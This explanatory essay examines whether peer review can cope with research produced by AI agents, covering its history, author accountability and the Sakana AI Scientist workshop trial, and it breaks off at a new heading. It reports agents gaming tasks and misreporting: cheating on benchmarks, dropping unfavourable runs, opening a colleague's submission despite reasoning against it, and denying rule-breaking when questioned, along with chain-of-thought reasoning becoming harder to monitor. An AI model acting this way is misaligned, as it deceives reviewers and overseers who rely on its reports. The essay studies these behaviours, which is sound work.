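# Can peer review be adapted to research done by AI?

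## What does peer review do, and what does it assume about authors?

In peer review, experts in a field assess a piece of research before a journal publishes it or a funder pays for it. These experts, known as reviewers or referees, usually work unpaid and often anonymously. They read the manuscript, write a report and advise an editor, who decides. According to American Scientist's *After Peer Review* (2025), the main value of peer review is that it raises researchers' own trust in a reported finding, which can then extend to policy decisions. Universities also rely on it, since hiring and promotion committees count peer-reviewed papers.

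Peer review developed around human authors, but AI systems now produce some research. A research agent is an AI system that carries out several stages of research by itself, such as choosing a hypothesis, running experiments and writing the paper. It is usually built around a language model connected to software that acts on what the model writes. For example, the model writes code, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to produce the next step. This loop can repeat hundreds of times without anyone looking. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and releases its results. Some operators steer the work closely, while others supply only a topic and a budget. AI-generated research is research in which agents did most of the intellectual work. A chemist who has a chatbot tidy the English of her paper has still done her own research,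 and the ordinary rules fit her well enough. Many cases fall in between, and for those the label matters less than whether some person followed the work closely enough to answer for it.

Editors and reviewers get a lot from an author besides the manuscript, and whether peer review can be adapted to AI-generated research depends on what they get.

### From submission to retraction

Suppose a team of doctors has tested a blood-pressure drug on 200 patients and wants to publish the result. One of them, the corresponding author, submits the manuscript and deals with the journal from then on. Under *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), that person typically supplies the details of authorship, the ethics committee's approval, the trial's registration and the authors' financial interests. The editors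 can look up a registration number, but they did not see the patients sign their consent forms, and they take the author's word for most of what the author declares. Nor do they establish who did the work, because the ICMJE leaves it to the authors to make sure that everyone listed qualifies as an author.

An editor then decides whether the paper deserves outside review. *Editorial and Peer-Review Process*, from the medical journal IJMS, describes three stages before external review: an administrative and technical check, an assessment of scope and article type, and an internal editorial assessment. A paper that fails at this point gets a desk rejection, meaning a rejection without full review. The editor relies mostly on the authors having sent something they worked on and believe in. A small staff can sort good papers from middling ones only while most submissions are serious.

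The remaining papers go to reviewers, commonly two or three. At some journals the reviewers do not learn the authors' names, though the editor knows them. The reviewers ask whether chance really decided which patients got the drug, whether enough of them finished the trial, and whether the conclusion follows from the numbers. They work from the authors' description and do not see the trial itself. If the authors write that nine patients dropped out, the reviewers may wonder whether nine is too many, but they will rarely question whether the number is accurate. In Physics Today's *In referees we trust?* (2017), the historian Melinda Baldwin quotes Michael Eisen, a cofounder of the publisher Public Library of Science, on what passing review means: "a few (1–4) people read it over and didn't see any major problems."

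The reports go back to the authors with questions, such as why the analysis left out the nine, or whether the team chose blood pressure at twelve weeks as its main outcome before or after it saw the data. The authors answer point by point, often with new analyses, and sometimes they argue that a reviewer is wrong. This step depends more than any other on the author having been present for the research, because much of a good answer comes from notebooks, memory, and knowing why the team abandoned the other method, rather than from the manuscript. Reviewers can also learn something from an evasive answer.

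The editor then decides whether to publish the paper. Reviewers at most journals only advise, and editors used to be touchy about this. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, quotes the editors of *The Lancet* insisting in 1989 that "reviewers are advisers not decision makers." If the editor accepts the paper, every author approves the final version.

The author's duties continue after publication. ICMJE expects the corresponding author to stay available to respond to critiques and to cooperate when the journal asks for data or further information. If a reader spots a wrong dose in a table but the conclusion still holds, the journal publishes a correction, which the authors normally write. If the findings can no longer be relied on, the journal retracts the paper by publishing a notice of withdrawal and marking the article, which stays visible. Honest authors sometimes request a retraction themselves.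 If an editor suspects fraud and the authors resist, the editor has little power to investigate, since a journal cannot seize a hospital's records. The editor instead asks the authors' employer to investigate. This can work because the author has an employer and a career to lose.

### How refereeing came about

Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society of London, founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 and ran it as a private venture. *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965* (Moxham and Fyfe, 2017) shows from the Society's archive that his main labour was finding enough to print, and that he only occasionally referred to any judgement but his own. Many scientists nevertheless believe that Oldenburg asked experts which papers to print, and that peer review is as old as the scientific journal. Baldwin traces this story to a 1971 article by the sociologists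 Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who had misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters.

The Society took the journal over in 1752, after the botanist and actor John Hill had published a book making fun of it. From then on, a committee voted on each paper by secret ballot, working from abstracts and officially without discussion. This gave the Society some protection from ridicule. But in a notice that it printed at the front of every part of the journal until 1957, the Society declined to answer for the facts or the reasoning in any paper, saying that those "must still rest on the credit or judgment of their respective authors."

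Written referees' reports became routine at the Royal Society in 1832. William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, had proposed that two fellows report on each paper and publish the report under their names, to stir up discussion and help fill a new periodical. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock took the first paper and struggled to write a report that both would sign. According to Moxham and Fyfe, within a year the Society had dropped joint verdicts and public reports and kept the confidential written opinion. Whewell may not deserve credit for inventing peer review, since the rules of 1752 had already let the committee consult any knowledgeable fellow. Yves Gingras, replying to Baldwin in Physics Today's *Peer review as conflict*, also objected that historians should look beyond Britain before crediting anyone with the invention.

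The purpose of refereeing kept changing. In 1832 the Society's president hoped that referees' reports would establish the importance of discoveries. By 1894 the Society was short of money and asked referees whether a paper could manage with fewer illustrations. Around the same time, scientists began to complain that there were too many papers and that too many were terrible. The physiologist Michael Foster called the bad ones "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science". With these complaints, scientists came to think of the referee as a guardian of the whole literature. The journal article had itself become prominent only fairly recently. *The Scientific Journal* (Csiszar, 2018) describes journals as relatively marginal around 1800, when academies and societies dominated elite science.

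Refereeing also did not always keep authors and reviewers apart. According to Physics Today's *What it was like to be peer reviewed in the 1860s*, authors at the Royal Society then had long personal exchanges with their reviewers. The physicist George Gabriel Stokes, the Society's secretary for three decades, paraphrased referees' comments in letters to authors and often sent them his own signed reports.

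Well into the twentieth century, a respectable journal could do without referees. In 1936 the editor of *Physical Review* sent Albert Einstein an anonymous critical report on his paper about gravitational waves. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show the manuscript to specialists before it was printed, and he took the paper elsewhere. His reaction was less odd than it now looks, because the journal had printed his previous submission, a famous attack on quantum mechanics, without consulting a referee. *Physical Review* did not require refereeing for all papers until the 1960s, and *Nature* did not until 1973.

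After the Second World War, government money produced more papers than journal editors could read, so they turned to outside reviewers. The editorial board of *Science*, tired of refereeing hundreds of papers itself, began to send them out in the 1950s. Baldwin thinks American politics, rather than workload, explains why refereeing became a mark of scientific legitimacy. In 1975 members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation, a federal funder, over grants they considered frivolous, and one demanded the referees' names. At the hearings that followed, scientists defended review by colleagues as indispensable. It let them account for public money while leaving the decisions to experts. Journals slowly adopted the term "peer review" over the 1970s. It had earlier meant the checks that American doctors made on one another and the panels that judged medical grants.

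Nobody designed peer review at one moment for one purpose. Baldwin observes that people only later expected refereeing to detect fraud and ensure accuracy. Adapting it to AI-generated research would therefore not violate an original plan. The harder constraint is the requirement that authors identify themselves, which stayed the same while the purposes of review changed. The Royal Society let referees be anonymous but not authors, because it wanted to know whose word it was printing.

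### Why a reader has to trust the author

The Royal Society's motto is *nullius in verba*, usually translated as "take no man's word for it." Steven Shapin, a historian of science, argued in *A Social History of Truth* (1994) that its early members could not have lived by it. Few of them could repeat an experiment that needed an air pump, so they had to decide whom to believe, and they relied on their class's code of honor. They trusted a gentleman's word because he lived on his own income, and so supposedly had no master to please, and because a reputation for lying would ruin him. Calling him a liar could lead to a duel. Robert Boyle's paid assistants did much of the work on his experiments, but the reports were trusted because Boyle vouched for them. This circle of gentlemen was narrow and self-serving, and its code excluded women and servants. Apart from the snobbery, Shapin's argument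 is that people accepted reports of experiments partly because of what the reporter stood to lose.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) and *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that science depends on trust more than ever. One of his examples is a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all of the work or fully checked it. He argues, roughly, that a reader who lacks the evidence for a claim can still have good reason to believe it if they have good reason to think that someone else has the evidence. But that reason holds only if the other person is truthful, competent, careful and aware of the limits of their own competence. Readers can seldom check those qualities without relying on yet more people. Hardwig concludes that one must either deny that most of modern science is knowledge or accept that knowledge can rest on trust, and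 he chooses the second.

Hardwig argued that replication and peer review reduce the need to trust researchers' character but don't remove it. Other teams never repeat most experiments, and reviewers mostly work from the same written account as everyone else.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested how many errors 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, could find from the written account alone. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, which were published trials with their authors' names removed, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. The team randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors. On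 the later papers they averaged 2.71 and 3.0, and training made little difference. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend it.

This was one journal and one kind of study, and a mathematician reading a proof works differently. Editors also use several reviewers, who together should catch more errors than one would, though the gain is smaller if they all spot the same glaring flaw. Still, the result is sobering, and later research has not found an easy remedy. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors. A careful reader could have found the errors in the *BMJ* papers, whereas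 invented data may leave no visible trace. If reviewers miss about seven in ten of the flaws they could see, the soundness of published work must depend greatly on what authors do before they submit.

### Who answers for a paper

Trust of this kind is easier to give when the trusted person will have to answer for abusing it. The political scientist Mark Bovens gave the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He wrote about governments, but the definition fits an author well. Someone who publishes a full description of what they did is not accountable under this definition if nobody can question or penalise them.

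In science, several groups share the work of holding authors to account. Reviewers question and judge a paper before publication and readers do so afterwards, but neither can do much to an author beyond withholding approval. Editors can reject or retract the paper. Employers and funders impose the heavier penalties, such as dismissal or the loss of a grant. This division works because all these groups are dealing with the same identifiable person.

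Medical editors have written this into their definition of an author. ICMJE recommends that a person count as an author only if they meet all four of these conditions:

- They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
- They drafted the work or revised it critically for important intellectual content.
- They approved the version for publication.
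- They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The committee's 1985 guidelines said that each author should have taken enough part in the work to "take public responsibility for the content," but this was a general principle stated above three conditions about contribution and approval. The editors added the fourth condition in August 2013 because some authors, when asked about possible misconduct, had replied that the part in question was somebody else's. An author must now also be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for which other parts. The fourth condition is also the committee's reason for not allowing chatbots to be listed as authors.

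The criteria come from medicine and don't fit other disciplines perfectly. The Council of Science Editors, in *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, reports growing concern about applying them everywhere, because research requires different contributions in different disciplines and the criteria are not always practical. The concern is mainly about who has contributed enough to be listed as an author, and does not extend to whether listed authors should answer for the paper.

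### Six assumptions

Editors and reviewers therefore rely on six assumptions about authors, none of which is true of every human author. Honorary authors may barely understand the papers that carry their names, and businesses known as paper mills sell fabricated articles to people who never ran an experiment. But the assumptions hold often enough for human authors that journals operate as if they always did, and nobody can take that reliability for granted with a research agent.

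1. Someone can question the author. Reviewers expect answers that draw on more than the manuscript, and readers may need answers years later.
2. Someone can sanction the author. A retraction or an employer's inquiry costs the author something, and the author knows this when writing the paper.
3. The author understands the work. They can explain why they chose one method over another, and they know where the result is weak.
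4. The author reports honestly what happened. Reviewers see the account and not the events, and on paper an invented patient looks much like a real one.
5. The author spends real effort on each paper. The labour of producing a manuscript limits how many reach reviewers, whose time is scarce even so. As early as 1950, Moxham and Fyfe report, a Royal Society fellow warned that with much more heavy refereeing "it is goodbye to any chance of doing real scientific work myself."
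6. The author is a peer of the reviewers. They share a training and a sense of what counts as good evidence, so reviewers know roughly which mistakes to look for, and the author will take a turn at reviewing other people's papers.

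## Which of those assumptions fail when an AI agent does the research?

A hypothetical paper proposes a new way to train software to recognise plant diseases in photographs. Its methods section specifies five training runs, each from a different random starting point, because a single run can come out well by luck. The results table gives the average of only four. They scored 84.1%, 83.8%, 84.4% and 83.7%, a mean of 84.0%, against 82.0% for the standard method. A reviewer asks what happened to the fifth run.

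The missing run, which the reviewer cannot see, scored 76.5%. Including it would lower the mean to 82.5% and remove most of the improvement. There may be a good reason to leave it out. If a disk filled up halfway through training, for example, the score comes from a program that hadn't finished training and isn't evidence about the method. But the author may instead have dropped the run because it lowered the average, and the paper would read the same in either case.

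### Three answers to the same question

If a doctoral student did the work, she can reply that the disk filled up. The reviewer can then ask whether she checked the other four runs for the same fault, and whether she found the fault before or after she saw the score. She may admit that she looked for a fault only because the score was low, or she may lie. Brian Martinson and colleagues surveyed 3,247 American scientists for *Scientists Behaving Badly* (2005), and 15.3% admitted that in the previous three years they had dropped data points on a gut feeling that they were inaccurate. But a student who lies risks losing her degree, and her supervisor and labmates, who were around at the time, could contradict her.

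Now suppose that an agent did the work and the operator kept everything. The log shows that the third run finished normally with 76.5%, that the model then wrote that this run looked like an outlier, and that the next version of the analysis script skipped it. This is a more reliable record of the order of events than the student's memory. Such a log can have hundreds of steps, but software can help people read it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that turns an agent's log into a step-by-step report and then into a short narrative tied to it. The log doesn't show whether the agent really skipped the run because it looked like an outlier, since the agent might have kept an equally odd run that scored 92%.

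In the last case, the operator saved only the manuscript and the final script, and the company that supplied the model has since withdrawn it. The script reads four result files and contains no trace of a fifth. The operator supplied a topic and a budget and never knew that a run was missing. They could put the reviewer's question to a newer model and get an explanation about hardware trouble. That explanation might be correct, but it would be a guess, because the newer model had no part in the work. Even if the log had survived, nobody could run the original model again with a high fifth score to see whether it still dropped the run.

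Cases like the last one may be common. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working research systems. Code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%. Some developers may keep such records privately. The survey also lists selecting results from many attempts after the fact as one way a machine-written paper can mislead.

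### Questioning a model about itself

An operator who still has the model can load the log back into it and ask why it dropped the run. The model then generates a new explanation, and unless the operator gave the agent some other store of memory, the only record it can draw on is the log, which the reviewer could read too. The explanation adds something only if models can report with some accuracy how they reach decisions, and researchers have begun to measure whether they can.

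Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and its explanation. Other models then had to predict its answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

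gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of some self-knowledge.

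However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose straight on and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

A second paper, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), found less self-knowledge. The researchers built software that edits a prompt, collects new answers and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. In one case, Google's model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the software renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. The researchers then trained two small models to predict the effects of such edits,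 each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, which is evidence against either model having private access to its own workings.

The two results may not conflict, since the second test used a different task and models with only about eight billion parameters. Even on the more favourable figures, a model's account of itself is modest evidence of how it tends to make decisions, and far too weak to show why it dropped one particular run. A reviewer's question is also harder than the ones in these experiments, because it comes weeks later and concerns one choice among hundreds.

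People are not very good at explaining their own choices either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A student's account of her motives may be just as unreliable, but she can usually supply surrounding facts that other people can confirm, such as when she noticed the full disk and whom she told.

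The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, looks like better evidence than an explanation it produces afterwards, but it can also mislead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models followed a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning, and others in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. A paragraph in the log that appears to weigh whether to exclude the run could therefore have been written after the model had decided. This evidence may also be getting worse. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that no leading developer publishes a full set of tests for faithfulness.

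An operator can rerun an agent to test why it did something, which nobody can do with the student. If the model is still available, the operator can recreate nearly the same situation many times with a different fifth score and count how often the agent leaves out the run. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one of their investigations at $1 to $2, though repeating part of a long research project would cost far more. Reruns can therefore answer some questions about an agent's behaviour, but the operator has to answer the rest from whatever they saved.

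### Understanding the work

These systems do seem to understand some things. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing that AI has resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. A good current model can read the plant-disease paper and explain the choice of method as well as most specialists could, which is enough for many of a reviewer's questions.

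Authors also know things that they leave out of the paper. The student knows that the method fails on blurred photographs because she lost a week to the problem. A fresh session of the agent's model, however capable, has no memory of the research and knows about the lost week only if the log records it. Ding and colleagues also cite criticism that current agents lack the unwritten knowledge people pick up in a laboratory. That lack would matter more if the research had involved living plants.

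An author should also know where the result is weak, and fluent self-criticism is not good evidence of that. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to pick out the answer that a teenager had written, then told them the correct answer and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. In 68 of 114 it used some form of the word "stereotype", often to say that it had treated enthusiasm about sport or a slip in grammar as adolescent. Yet when the models worked without knowing the answer, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. A reviewer who read only its explanations would have thought it unusually aware of its own bias.

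The operator is responsible for understanding the paper but may not be able to. A plant scientist who runs an agent in her own field can often judge its choices, but someone who only gave the agent a topic may understand the finished paper less well than its reviewers do.

### Honesty about what happened

AI agents differ too much in how honestly they report their work to be trusted or distrusted as a group. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It counted how often agents went for a high score without doing the task, across 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An operator's choice among these models can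 therefore change the cheating rate nearly eightyfold.

Even if an agent rarely cheats when given the chance, it can still be likely to cheat at some point in a project. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target rate should be very close to 0%, because agents meet such chances many times a day. If a research project offered 50 independent chances to cheat, the probability that the agent would cheat at least once would be about 33% at a rate of 0.8% per chance, and about 88% at 4.1%. Real projects won't match these assumptions exactly, but a long paper gives an agent many places to go wrong, and a reviewer sees few of them.

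The rates also depend heavily on the test. Phan and colleagues gave nine agents assignments that called for honest work and planted a clue to a shortcut in most of them. Overall, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In the mathematical tasks, where agents had to prove an open conjecture on their own but could find a link to someone else's claimed proof, every agent cheated at least 52% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 62% of the time. Looking up a proof is a milder offence than inventing a result, and mathematicians routinely do it when it isn't forbidden. Still, the same model looks fairly trustworthy on one set of tasks and quite untrustworthy on another, so an editor would have to know which set resembles the submitted research.

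An AI agent can state an intention and then immediately act against it, as happened in one protein-design task. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities. After a checking program had rejected seven of its designs, it found a colleague's submission. According to the summary of its reasoning, it thought that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its capabilities and that it shouldn't look, but it opened the file with its next command.

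Asking an AI agent afterwards what it did doesn't reliably help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models through hacking exercises with fixed rules, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When testers asked the models about these attempts, the models did not consistently acknowledge them and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some models may have misunderstood the rules, but that hardly matters to a reviewer, because an author who sincerely thinks it is fine to drop bad runs will not mention them.

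None of these tests involves a research paper with a missing run. The closest is *BAITBENCH* (2026), which gives agents data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task the data contain no pattern, so an honest agent would report finding nothing. The designers withhold part of the data, which lacks the shortcut, and an agent that has manufactured a gain scores well on the public part and badly on the withheld part.

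Tests like these make up for part of what peer review loses. Anyone can give a model dozens of planted opportunities to be dishonest before it is used for research, and publish the results. No university does this to its students before letting them publish, and most students would object. An operator's honesty therefore also depends on which model they choose and whether they tell the editor which one it was. A good average result still can't show that a particular agent reported a particular experiment truthfully.

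### What would a penalty mean?

A retraction warns readers as well as deterring scientists, and dismissing the offender afterward prevents more damage. Some of this carries over to agents. Journals could count retractions by model version, and readers could use the count like a safety record. A conference could refuse papers from a model with a bad record, as long as operators truthfully declared which model they had used.

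Deterrence is harder to carry over to AI agents. A model has no job or income to lose, and it does not have to live with the reputation of having had a paper retracted. It could still behave as if penalties mattered, since it learned from the writing of people who fear them, but the evidence for that is poor. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less in episodes where they wrote that someone might be testing their honesty. Telling agents "Don't cheat!" or reminding them to submit their own work often cut the rate substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after the reminder about its own work.

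The developer can retrain the model, which may well change its behaviour, but this is more like a car recall than a punishment. The journal cannot order it, and the retrained model will serve thousands of operators who had nothing to do with the paper. Careless retraining can also backfire. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a model's written reasoning can teach the model to leave that content out while the behaviour continues.

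So the penalty has to fall on a person or an organisation, and the obvious candidate is the operator. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the standard reason to doubt that this is fair. He argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about its behaviour and had enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for a faulty design and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns acquires behaviour that its manufacturer did not write and its operator cannot predict, even in principle, so neither has the necessary control. Nor can the machine itself properly be blamed. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

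His critics dispute different steps of the argument. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), objects to treating the machine as if it acted alone, because it usually works under people who set its goals, watch it and can switch it off, and responsibility can rest with them. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility takes several forms and that our practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks why such a gap, if it exists, would be so bad. We also commonly hold people responsible for risks they chose to take, as when a drunk driver answers for a crash even though he could not control the car at that moment.

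Publishing is a fairly easy case for the critics. A self-driving car can injure someone before anybody has time to intervene, but an agent that drops a run misleads no reader until a person submits the paper or sets up a system that submits papers without asking. The operator could not have predicted the dropped run, but did decide to release a paper that nobody had checked. The operator is therefore guilty of negligence, a lesser charge than fraud and one that employers and journals already know how to handle.

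Blaming the operator doesn't answer the reviewer's question, though. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves the blame, from gaps in accountability, where nobody can explain what happened. If a university dismisses the operator who kept no log, there is still no explanation of the fifth run. Bovens's definition of accountability includes both explanation and consequences, and here there are only consequences. Whether a named person can honestly take on both is a separate question.

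### Is the agent a peer?

Human authors forget a control group, or test twenty outcomes and report one. Agents make these mistakes too, because they learned from the same literature, and they follow its conventions closely enough that their papers look like the work of a trained colleague. But some of their errors have other causes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting the user's code into MATLAB. Through tests, they traced this to the model's strong habit of plotting sine waves in MATLAB, which never appeared with two other programming languages. A reviewer who knows the field well would have no particular reason to check whether an agent had replaced the measurements with a sine wave.

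Such faults also repeat across papers. Two careless students usually make different mistakes, so a second laboratory's result gives some protection against errors in the first. If both laboratories use the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than it seems. Besides being honest, naming the model could help reviewers learn its typical errors over time, as they once learned those of human authors.

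An agent has no obligation to review other papers in return for having its own reviewed. Its operator can do so if qualified. Many operators will be, but someone who has published in a field only through an agent is not a peer in that field either.

### Was human accountability any better?

A sceptic can object that these comparisons hold agents to the standard of a human author who seldom exists. In 2015 the two largest teams at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, and no reviewer could have questioned more than a handful. In a worse case from medicine, the drug company Wyeth paid a firm to prepare articles favourable to its hormone therapy, which academics then signed, as Adriane Fugh-Berman showed from court documents in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (2010). In 2023 the publisher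 Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles after finding that their peer review had been compromised, and paper mills were behind many of them. An agent with a complete log is easier to examine than any of these authors.

The sceptic can also object on principle that marking a paper down because a machine wrote it looks like prejudice. The Higgs boson has the same mass whoever measures it, and the sociologist Robert Merton held that scientists should judge a claim without regard to the personal or social attributes of whoever makes it.

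The principle is right about truth, but a reader of the plant-disease paper has to decide whether to believe that the method works without already knowing whether it does. Suppose the student and the agent without records produced the same manuscript, word for word. The claim would be equally true or false in both cases, and the reader would still have better grounds for believing the student's version, because someone can ask her about the fifth run and she has reason not to lie. Merton's rule excludes attributes that have no bearing on the evidence, such as nationality, but whether anyone can find out what happened to a missing run does bear on it.

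On this view, the bad human cases support the worry about agents. Ghostwritten articles caused a scandal because readers had relied on the judgement of doctors who had barely exercised it. Hindawi retracted papers after it emerged that nobody had been vouching for the work. The Higgs paper is different because large physics collaborations review their own results at length before submitting them. The collaboration can also identify the people who built and ran each part of the detector, though few readers could.

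The sceptic still has a point, because if thin accountability gives readers less reason to trust an agent's paper, it does the same for a person's. An editor who rejects a fully logged agent's paper but accepts one signed by an honorary author is rejecting the one that readers have more reason to trust. An unaccountable author also matters more for some claims than for others. If the plant-disease paper comes with its photographs and a working program, a reader can test the program on new photographs and needs little trust in whoever trained it. But if it reports a field trial from a past summer, the reader has to take nearly all of it on trust.

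## What has happened when AI-generated papers were sent to reviewers?

Reviewers have judged real papers much like the hypothetical plant-disease paper. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners sent three papers by their research agent, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. One of them used a public dataset of crop pests and diseases. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the system and the trial.

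### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

The operator supplies a broad topic, and the system then works through four phases.

1. **Ideas.** A language model proposes research directions, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments. The system searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
2. **Experiments.** The model writes code and the system runs it. If the code crashes, the system may try to repair it. If it works, the model writes variations, and another model picks the most promising ones to develop further. The work moves from a first prototype through tuning and the main experiments to ablations, which change or remove one component at a time to see what it contributes.
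3. **Writing.** The model fills in a blank conference template from its notes and graphs, and searches the literature for papers to cite. A second model that can read images checks the figures and captions.
4. **Review.** An automated reviewer scores the result.

All this takes between a few hours and a little over 15. Because the second phase keeps the best version at every stage, it will sometimes keep one that did well by luck. The AI Scientist can repeat an experiment from different random starting points and report the average and the spread, which helps if it reports all the repeats.

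### One acceptance, more or less

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on the limits of deep learning, including failed ideas. Its organisers and the ICLR leadership agreed to the trial. They told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and reviewers could opt out of reviewing any that might be.

People chose the three papers. Lu and colleagues say they picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and selected papers that fitted the topic, were correctly formatted and came with code that ran and did what the idea required. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that the team looked through the generated papers and submitted what it thought were the top three. Nobody edited the papers. Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, since the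 system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. That is true of the three papers, but any success rate from the trial applies only to a shortlist. The team had also checked that the code matched the idea, which reviewers usually leave to the author.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33. This was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and placed the paper in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not reach the threshold. The successful paper was about a method meant to help neural networks understand new combinations of familiar parts, as someone who knows "jump" and "twice" understands "jump twice". *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the *Nature* paper, includes the system's original proposal. The proposal's goal was to demonstrate significant improvements,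 but the finished paper reported that the method had run into obstacles.

The agent's admission of failure is weak evidence of its honesty. The system's writing instructions were adapted to a workshop that wanted negative results, so admitting failure didn't hurt the paper's chances. Negative results are hard to review from a manuscript, since a method can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code is faulty. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the system's common failures, so the team's check of the code was important.

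The team had decided beforehand to withdraw all three papers whatever the reviewers thought, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had agreed on rules for such work. The organisers therefore never made a final decision on the successful one. They said they would very likely have accepted it, though Sakana AI concedes that they could still have rejected it. Most accounts of the trial use "accepted" to mean that the paper's scores were high enough.

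The team also reviewed the papers itself and concluded that none met the standards of ICLR's main conference. It found what it called embarrassing citation errors, including one in which the system credited a standard type of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 work. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that the papers "are okay but not great" and that their parts did not fit together well. Outsiders have been harsher. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Beel and colleagues in which The AI Scientist presented established techniques as new and left sections incomplete.

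The trial used models from early 2025 or before. Lu and colleagues found that their automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models, so a repeat today would probably go better. But the workshop had no exchange between authors and reviewers, so nobody asked The AI Scientist about a missing run, and a repeat in the same format would leave out that exchange too.

### Who answered the reviewers at ACL?

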